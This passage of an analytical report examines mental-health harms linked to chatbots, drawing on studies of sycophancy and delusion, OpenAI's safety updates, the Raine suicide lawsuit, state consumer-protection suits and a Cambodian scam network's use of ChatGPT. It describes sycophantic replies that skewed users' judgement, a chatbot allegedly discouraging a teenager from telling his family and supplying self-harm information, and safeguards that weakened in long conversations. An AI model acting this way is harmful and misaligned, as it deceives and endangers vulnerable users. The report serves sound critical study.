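Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many of those crises ChatGPT caused. Some people have psychotic episodes or consider suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and among 800 million users, many will write to ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse, left others unaffected, and persuaded others to call a crisis line. To distinguish these groups, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The numbers do show that OpenAI has very many vulnerable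 users, so a small change in the model's behaviour can affect many of them.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that 0.076% of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort reality. The closeness of this figure to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms, regardless of ChatGPT's replies, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whatever that person's state of mind. Their study is therefore more informative about the model's part in the harm. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. They looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from one day to the next.

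In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the clinical notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, and seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots without harm.

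Bergson and colleagues note that their figure of 0.013% of patients agrees with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The agreement means little, because patients and messages are different units. The 28 cases are probably an undercount, since a case was counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

The dates of the cases suggest a link to GPT-4o but can't establish one. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after the model's launch in May 2024, a period that makes up only 57% of the time studied. But chatbot use was already growing, and clinicians had more reason to ask about it once newspapers began reporting on it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair judgement of the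 clinical evidence, but the chat logs make it likely that chatbots contributed in particular cases. Nobody knows how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

### What the experiments found

Randomised experiments can test for causation, at least for milder effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

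People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose marriage was breaking down during those weeks might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average use was only about five minutes a day. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all is good or bad for people.

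The effects of the assigned conditions are less clear. According to the March 2025 text, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) later summarized the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The later account is safer, because voice users talked for longer as a result of their assigned condition, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can produce misleading differences.

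Cheng and colleagues varied how much a model agreed with people, which that trial had not done. They first measured how sycophantic existing models were. They gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also used 2,000 posts from an online forum whose writers other members had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

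They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. On a seven-point scale, people who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who received disapproval, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement.

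Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor being told that the advice came from an AI system changed how they judged the conflict. A label saying "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to protect users.

The experiments lacked a neutral comparison, so part of the effect could come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it does. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model felt more certain of their views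 than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. This is not conclusive, because Cheng and colleagues found in their own work that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, though they did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it appeared after only three weeks of using a model that had no memory of earlier sessions.

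In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. OpenAI's first response to the April episode had been to offer users more control over ChatGPT's personality. If people prefer the flattering version when they can choose, that control does not solve the problem.

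None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot can induce a delusion or a suicidal crisis, and none could have done so ethically. They show that a chatbot's agreement slightly changes ordinary people's judgement and relationships. The evidence for the severe cases comes from the logs and medical records.

### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user trials look good, and to announcing small updates as well as large ones. It said volunteers would try some models before general release. These changes address the mistakes of April, though outsiders cannot see how often employees' concerns have since stopped a launch.

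GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated the default model again on 3 October.

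More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped with the October update. They wrote ideal answers, rated replies and reviewed OpenAI's definitions of good and bad responses. The company trained the model to point lonely users towards other people and to avoid confirming delusions. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

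OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. From real ChatGPT use, it estimated that replies falling short of its standard had become about 65% rarer on severe mental illness and on suicide, and about 80% rarer on emotional reliance, compared with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians also compared the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, and an automated test compared the new model with the earlier GPT-5:

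| Subject | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Replies that met OpenAI's standard: August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence of the three. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so part of the improvement on the other two measures may come from the model learning to meet the guides' criteria. By the clinicians' ratings, roughly half to three-fifths of the undesired replies remained. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as an undesired reply is itself uncertain. Their review and the automated test both used deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rate in everyday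 use should be much lower.

In the October report, OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a new set of hard cases. If that means one failure in 20 difficult conversations, it is a large improvement but still leaves many failures among a million people in crisis. In May 2026, OpenAI described another update, which uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up gradually. In the company's tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, so this safeguard at least does not reduce user approval. The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out slow-growing dependence and most delusions.

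### Why some users wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many protested. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available through the API. It retired the model as planned. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered similar warmth, but did not cite psychological harm.

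*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that GPT-4o had about 100,000 remaining users, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service with over 800 million weekly users, so the real number may have been several times higher. Some of them used the API to build their own substitutes, which may lack the safeguards that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

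Many objections had nothing to do with companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. They lost that work without notice in August 2025 and found GPT-5 less creative. Others complained that they had no say. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme, and about 15% described personal experiences with the model.

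Some users, though, had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and they called its successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that their reaction was closer to grief than to a judgement of the new model's abilities. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially excluded people practise their social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend. Users also disliked a new system that could switch them to another model partway through a sensitive conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025).

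These users' attachment to GPT-4o, like a thumbs-up, does not prove that the model was good for them. But OpenAI's first attempt to remove it was careless, because the company gave the most attached users, whom it had reason to worry about, no time to prepare. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice the second time.

OpenAI now lets users set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a reasonable compromise, because endorsement distorted people's judgement but a friendly tone did not. If the setting changes only the tone, a warm model can still tell a user that they owe their sister an apology.

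### How newer models behave

Newer models seem better at resisting users' delusions. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in extended conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant, in use in early 2026, was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. Simulated patients are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *DelusionEval* (2026), a newer test of chatbots, is based on the view that tests should reflect long conversations with vulnerable people, which general collections of chats don't capture.

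Milder sycophancy persists. In a 2026 study that Willison quotes, Anthropic used a classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A model can rarely check a user's account of these subjects, since it gets only one side of a quarrel and cannot test a claim to have received a divine message.

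## The Raine case and the state lawsuits: who is responsible for an unintended use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had been using GPT-4o, but the update that made the model unusually flattering came two weeks after his death and cannot have played a part. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company. Much of the case concerns who is responsible when a model harms someone who used it in a way its deployer did not intend.

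### What the parents allege

The parents' allegations come from the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC. No court has tested the allegations, and the lawyers chose which messages to quote.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he told it he felt lonely and anxious, and later that he had suicidal thoughts. The parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, claimed to know him better than his brother did, discouraged him from alerting his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. By March 2025 he was allegedly spending almost four hours a day on it.

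The parents argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent. They point to its memory of personal details, which was on by default, its human-sounding sympathy, its flattery and its invitations to send another message. They also blame changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for its models' behaviour, and in the earlier guidelines. Under the guidelines, from July 2022, the model was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. Under the new Model Spec of May 2024, it was supposed to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The parents say that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking.

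The documents the parents quote support part of their argument. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, which need not include a teenager saying that he feels hopeless. The 2025 version still included the rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so the replies the parents describe would have broken OpenAI's own standard. Their objection to the instruction never to quit is stronger, because that instruction left the model no way to end a conversation that was going badly. A flat refusal also has a drawback, since it turns away someone who may have told nobody else. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a middle course, in which the chatbot should say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. The parents cite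 this proposal with approval.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems recorded the crisis. A classifier allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also stored his age. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, yet OpenAI never ended a conversation with Adam or notified his parents.

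A score from a program does not mean that any employee knew about Adam. ChatGPT has so many users in distress that OpenAI's staff could hardly read every flagged message. But a program could have searched for a tenfold rise in flags on a 16-year-old's account, which would have picked out far fewer accounts than a single flag. The same classifier allegedly gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%. The parents can use both facts to argue that OpenAI either did nothing with an accurate warning or relied on a defective safeguard.

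Their account of the launch concerns what OpenAI could have known beforehand. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's release forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time, so that months of planned testing shrank to one week. They base this partly on press reports and employees' remarks. OpenAI replied that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News story reposted by 1001rss.

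Both statements could be true, depending on what the tests measured. The parents cite figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with one question and one answer, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests used different prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, OpenAI could have run tests with several rounds before launch, and a failure rate of more than one in four would have been easy to see. On the day Adam died, Altman defended iterative deployment to a conference audience as a way of "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". But OpenAI did not need to release the model to learn of this weakness, and the stakes were not low for a teenager in crisis.

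### The misuse defence, term by term

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. In the sentence that attracted the most attention, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argues that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

The list is less unusual for a court filing than it looks. A defendant in California can lose a defence by leaving it out of its answer, and may plead defences that contradict each other, so lawyers tend to include every defence they might need. But OpenAI went beyond boilerplate by naming the rules it says Adam broke.

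OpenAI surely did not design ChatGPT for planning a suicide, which would make that an "unintended use", but this doesn't help OpenAI much. Under California law, as the Raines' lawyers summarise it, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". A furniture maker, for example, has to expect that some people will stand on its chairs to change a light bulb, even though it intends them for sitting.

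"Unauthorized use" would mean use without permission. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports OpenAI's argument that Adam should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The parents respond that OpenAI did not check anyone's age or consent, and they say in their complaint that Adam had a paid subscription. Permission also matters less in product law than in contract law. A manufacturer generally owes a duty to the people its product is likely to reach, which in California includes bystanders who never agreed to anything.

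OpenAI also relies on a limit on liability in its terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. This is in tension with the argument about consent, because if Adam was too young to accept the terms by himself, it is harder to hold him to a clause in them. California lets minors cancel most contracts anyway.

"Misuse" and "improper use" would mean use against the maker's instructions or against common sense. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI's rules prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it should count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable,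 the maker is still liable, but a jury may reduce the award for the user's share of the fault. For example, if a jury set damages at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to the user, the company would owe $8 million. OpenAI's claim that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part" allows for such a reduction. The jury would have to compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonable 16-year-old, not an adult.

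That makes "unforeseeable use" the most important item on the list and probably the hardest to prove. OpenAI can hardly claim it did not expect a distressed teenager to talk to ChatGPT about suicide. It had tested GPT-4 for advice on self-harm before releasing it in 2023, and its Model Spec included instructions for answering people who mention suicide. The Raines' lawyers also quote Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

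OpenAI could describe the use more narrowly, as use by someone who kept getting around the safeguards for months. But almost any event looks unforeseeable when described in enough detail, which is why courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Users also try to get around chatbot safeguards often enough that OpenAI has a rule against it.

The date when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations could matter more. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, and wrote that it had learned of it "over time". If internal records show that OpenAI knew before April 2025, the failure itself was foreseeable, regardless of what the user did. If OpenAI found out later, the parents would have to argue that proper testing would have revealed the weakness.

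### How usage rules help both sides

OpenAI can argue that Adam did something its published rules forbade, but his parents can use the same rules as evidence that the company foresaw the danger. Similarly, a hotel that puts up a sign saying "No children in the pool without an adult" shows that it expects children to get in, and a court might ask why it didn't also put up a fence.

Blaming a user for breaking the rule against self-harm is also odd, because a person in crisis is unlikely to read a usage policy. The rule is a poor warning too, because it prohibits a use without mentioning that the chatbot might make a crisis worse. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

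Companies might write vaguer policies if courts treat every rule as proof that the company foresaw the harm. The risk is limited because the parents have plenty of other evidence of what OpenAI expected, including its tests and its instructions to the model. A company that deleted its rule on self-harm would still have those records, and it would lose its best evidence that it had tried to set limits.

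### Cause and earlier risk

OpenAI's arguments about cause are more serious than its claim of misuse. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI says that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. OpenAI says he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people in his life had ignored his repeated requests for help. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

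The two sides agree on part of Adam's history. The parents' own lawyers quote a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But earlier risk does not by itself clear a company, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian with brittle bones is still responsible for the fractures. The parents need to show that the design was a "substantial factor" in his death, not that it was the only one.

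The parents must show that the death would probably not have happened without the defect. A jury would therefore have to imagine the same teenager using a chatbot that ended the conversations, refused certain answers or alerted his parents, and existing experiments cannot settle what would have happened. Courts have also often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to what someone else did earlier. The parents' argument about causation is strongest where ChatGPT allegedly gave practical help or discouraged him from alerting his family, because a jury can consider the outcome without those particular replies. It is weaker where they blame the product's general warmth.

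The 100 referrals do not rule out dangerous answers at other times, because ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The parents also say that ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning, even in a first exchange. The complete chats should show when the referrals and the harmful replies occurred. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that need more context. It submitted the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. According to its update of 17 December 2025, the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

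In a later case, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI cannot point to years of earlier documented risk. But his family may find it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, because the lack of another known cause is weak evidence that it did.

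### Is a chatbot's reply somebody else's content?

OpenAI also argues that Section 230 bars the parents' claims. This 1996 American law says that a website may not be treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", so people generally cannot sue a social network over a stranger's defamatory post.

Section 230 protects OpenAI only for information provided by "another" party, and ChatGPT itself produced the replies Adam received. The law also counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as its provider. OpenAI could argue that a model only recombines other people's text, or that it follows the user's lead, but neither argument fits a reply that addresses one teenager by drawing on a stored memory of his life. The parents also base their claims on ChatGPT's design and missing warnings, not on OpenAI's role as a publisher. NBC's report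 calls the law's application to AI uncertain, which is fair as long as higher courts have not ruled, but Section 230 looks like one of OpenAI's weaker defences.

Some of the parents' claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, traditionally applies to goods such as cars and ladders, not to services or ideas. In the best-known ruling on chatbots so far, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies to proceed in May 2025. The company's app lets users talk to fictional characters, and the mother sued after her 14-year-old son died. According to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), the judge found that the app may count as a product and that the defendants owed a duty of care that could support a negligence claim.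 She also rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

The ruling is of limited help to the Raines because it does not bind a California court, and it decided only that the claims could go forward, not whether the alleged facts were true. The parties to a related case in Colorado agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, which would end that dispute without resolving the legal question. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the Raines can still rely on their negligence claims. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so the evidence about the rushed launch would matter more.

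### The states' different route

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Such laws generally prohibit companies from making claims likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents.

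The states' deception claims avoid the hardest parts of the Raine case, because a state that proves deception usually does not have to show that the product caused a particular death. If a company advertises a medicine bottle as childproof and one child in five can open it, the advertisement is misleading even if no child has swallowed a pill. It also does not matter much whether a particular teenager broke the rules, since a claim that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers was true or false when their parents read it. Misuse could even support the states' case, because they also allege that some safeguards are easy to circumvent.

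The states have to identify a claim specific enough to be false. Bernard and Hendrix list several that the states consider part of a façade of safety, including OpenAI's nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the ratings of its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. The age ratings are the most promising, because parents rely on them and a court can compare them with what the app did. Nonprofit status is weak evidence of whether a chatbot is safe for a child. Phrases such as "trustworthy and reliable", which the states also attack, are close to the general praise that courts often excuse as salesmanship.

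OpenAI has a defence here that it lacks in the Raine case, because it has published many of its models' weaknesses, for instance in the GPT-4 system card. It is harder to accuse a company of hiding a problem it has disclosed, although the disclosure also helps to prove that the company knew. The strength of the defence depends on who read the disclosure. Few parents study a technical report before letting a child use an app, and caveats in a report for researchers would not make a reassuring page for parents accurate.

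Florida had targeted such a page four months earlier. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, opens with the rebuttal "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's online guide to parental controls. The suit names Altman as a defendant alongside the company. Rinkerman describes it as the first suit a state has brought against OpenAI, and notes that Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation. Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel, under nine different laws, and could reach different results.

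Besides suicide, the eight states' allegations cover encouragement of violence and delusions, poor tax advice, the collection of children's data without proper consent, and AI agents that act against their users' intentions. Several states also allege dangerous medical advice, as do private plaintiffs. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

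OpenAI would have more trouble arguing misuse in that case. People ask ChatGPT about their medicines every day, and someone who asks how to take less of one has not obviously broken a rule or tried to get around a safeguard. The harm would have come from a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Causation may also be easier to prove, since doctors know a good deal about what happens when people with epilepsy stop their treatment.

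OpenAI told the states that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states recently succeeded against Meta, which in August 2026 agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial and settled the claims of nearly every state. Because Meta settled, the case doesn't show how a court would rule on OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT.

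### Where the cases stand

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025 seven other groups of plaintiffs asked for their cases to be handled jointly with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order joined 12 cases and paused them until a coordinating judge was assigned. Joint handling saves the courts from deciding the same questions repeatedly, but it can delay the Raines' case, which was filed first.

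The proceeding had grown to 33 coordinated suits by the beginning of December, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits are under way in San Francisco, but KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports that the families are still finding out whether the law allows them to hold the company responsible.

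No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death or whether his use of it was unforeseeable. Other open questions are whether ChatGPT is a product under California law, whether Section 230 covers its replies, and whether OpenAI's safety claims deceived anyone. According to Rinkerman, one of the central unresolved questions is whether chatbot providers have a duty to identify likely misuse and users with bad motives. That duty would matter even more when a user threatens other people, as in the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

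### Protections for minors

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The Raines' lawyers say the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. The two descriptions may be compatible, because an alert for acute distress would not cover every mention of suicide.

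The lawyers' other criticism, that the controls are optional, is more convincing. Parents have to find them and switch them on, and those who don't suspect a problem have little reason to. If, for example, 10% of parents linked their accounts and the system recognised 80% of crises, alerts would reach the parents of only 8% of teenagers in crisis. Perfect detection would raise that only to 10%, so getting more families to use the controls would help far more.

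In January 2026 OpenAI began to introduce age estimation, which uses signals such as the times of day when an account is active to estimate whether the user is under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for teenagers. This protects young people whose parents have done nothing, but it also treats some adults as children. It might not have changed much for Adam, because ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that he was 16, but no safeguard acted on that information.

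OpenAI now also offers teenagers their own version, ChatGPT for Teens. The company told Levy that its safeguards for teenagers are designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content, and that ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. Since May 2026, adults have had an option comparable to parental alerts. They can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify after trained reviewers have looked at a possible crisis.

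There is little public evidence on how well any of this works. The Raines' lawyers cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the parental controls within minutes, which shows that a determined teenager could do so but not how many do. OpenAI says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures describe typical teenagers, not the ones at risk. If one teenager in 100 spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would still be about 12 minutes. A better test would compare what happened to teenagers in crisis with and without an alert.

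California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some protections for users of companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and for referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

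Whether the law covers a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT is debatable, but Adam's alleged use of it comes close to the law's definition. The law came too late to apply to his parents' case, but it weakens the defense in later cases that such use was unforeseeable, because a company legally required to prepare for suicidal users can hardly claim that it did not expect them.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued, a figure outsiders have not had before. But a referral is only a message on a screen, and OpenAI counted more than 100 that Adam received.

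## Scam compounds using ChatGPT: financial harm to people who never used the model

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern people who used ChatGPT themselves, but a fraud victim may never have opened it. If a scammer messages her on WhatsApp, she can't tell that a language model translated the message, and age checks and parental controls in ChatGPT won't protect her. To protect her, OpenAI has to recognise the scammer, who wants the model to work normally, as other users do.

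OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned earlier that year. The network was very likely based in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. In these compounds, criminal groups house workers, many of them trafficked, who defraud strangers online. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

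### What the Poipet network did

The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often mixed them. Some operators posed as romantic partners and, once a target trusted them, suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling site staff offering bonuses, or as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes.

OpenAI divides such scams into three stages: the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). For the ping, operators used ChatGPT to research material for dating profiles, create social media posts, and write or translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. For the zing, they professed love, promised risk-free profits, asked targets to keep the conversation secret, or warned that an invented bonus was about to expire. For the sting, they asked targets to pay a deposit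 to unlock a reward, an activation fee or a supposed fine, and then to send a screenshot of the transfer. They also generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens to make their stories more believable.

Some users also used ChatGPT to draft announcements, translate messages between colleagues, and keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. Others used it to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, housing and work permits. According to The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, these advertisements targeted people in India. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and the risk that trafficked workers might face prosecution.

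OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the records fit what former workers say about compounds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. Managers threatened workers who missed their quotas and kept them in debt with inflated charges. One insider reported being billed for "breathing seaside air".

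Forced labor in scam compounds makes it harder to say who is responsible. The person typing breaks OpenAI's rules but may be acting under threat of violence, while the people who keep the money may never use the account themselves. A ban cuts both off from the account but doesn't free the worker.

The victims' total losses are unknown. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. In some messages, the scammers mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. Scammers may exaggerate to impress their supervisors, but they have no reason to tell ChatGPT about every payment.

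### Why most of the requests look harmless

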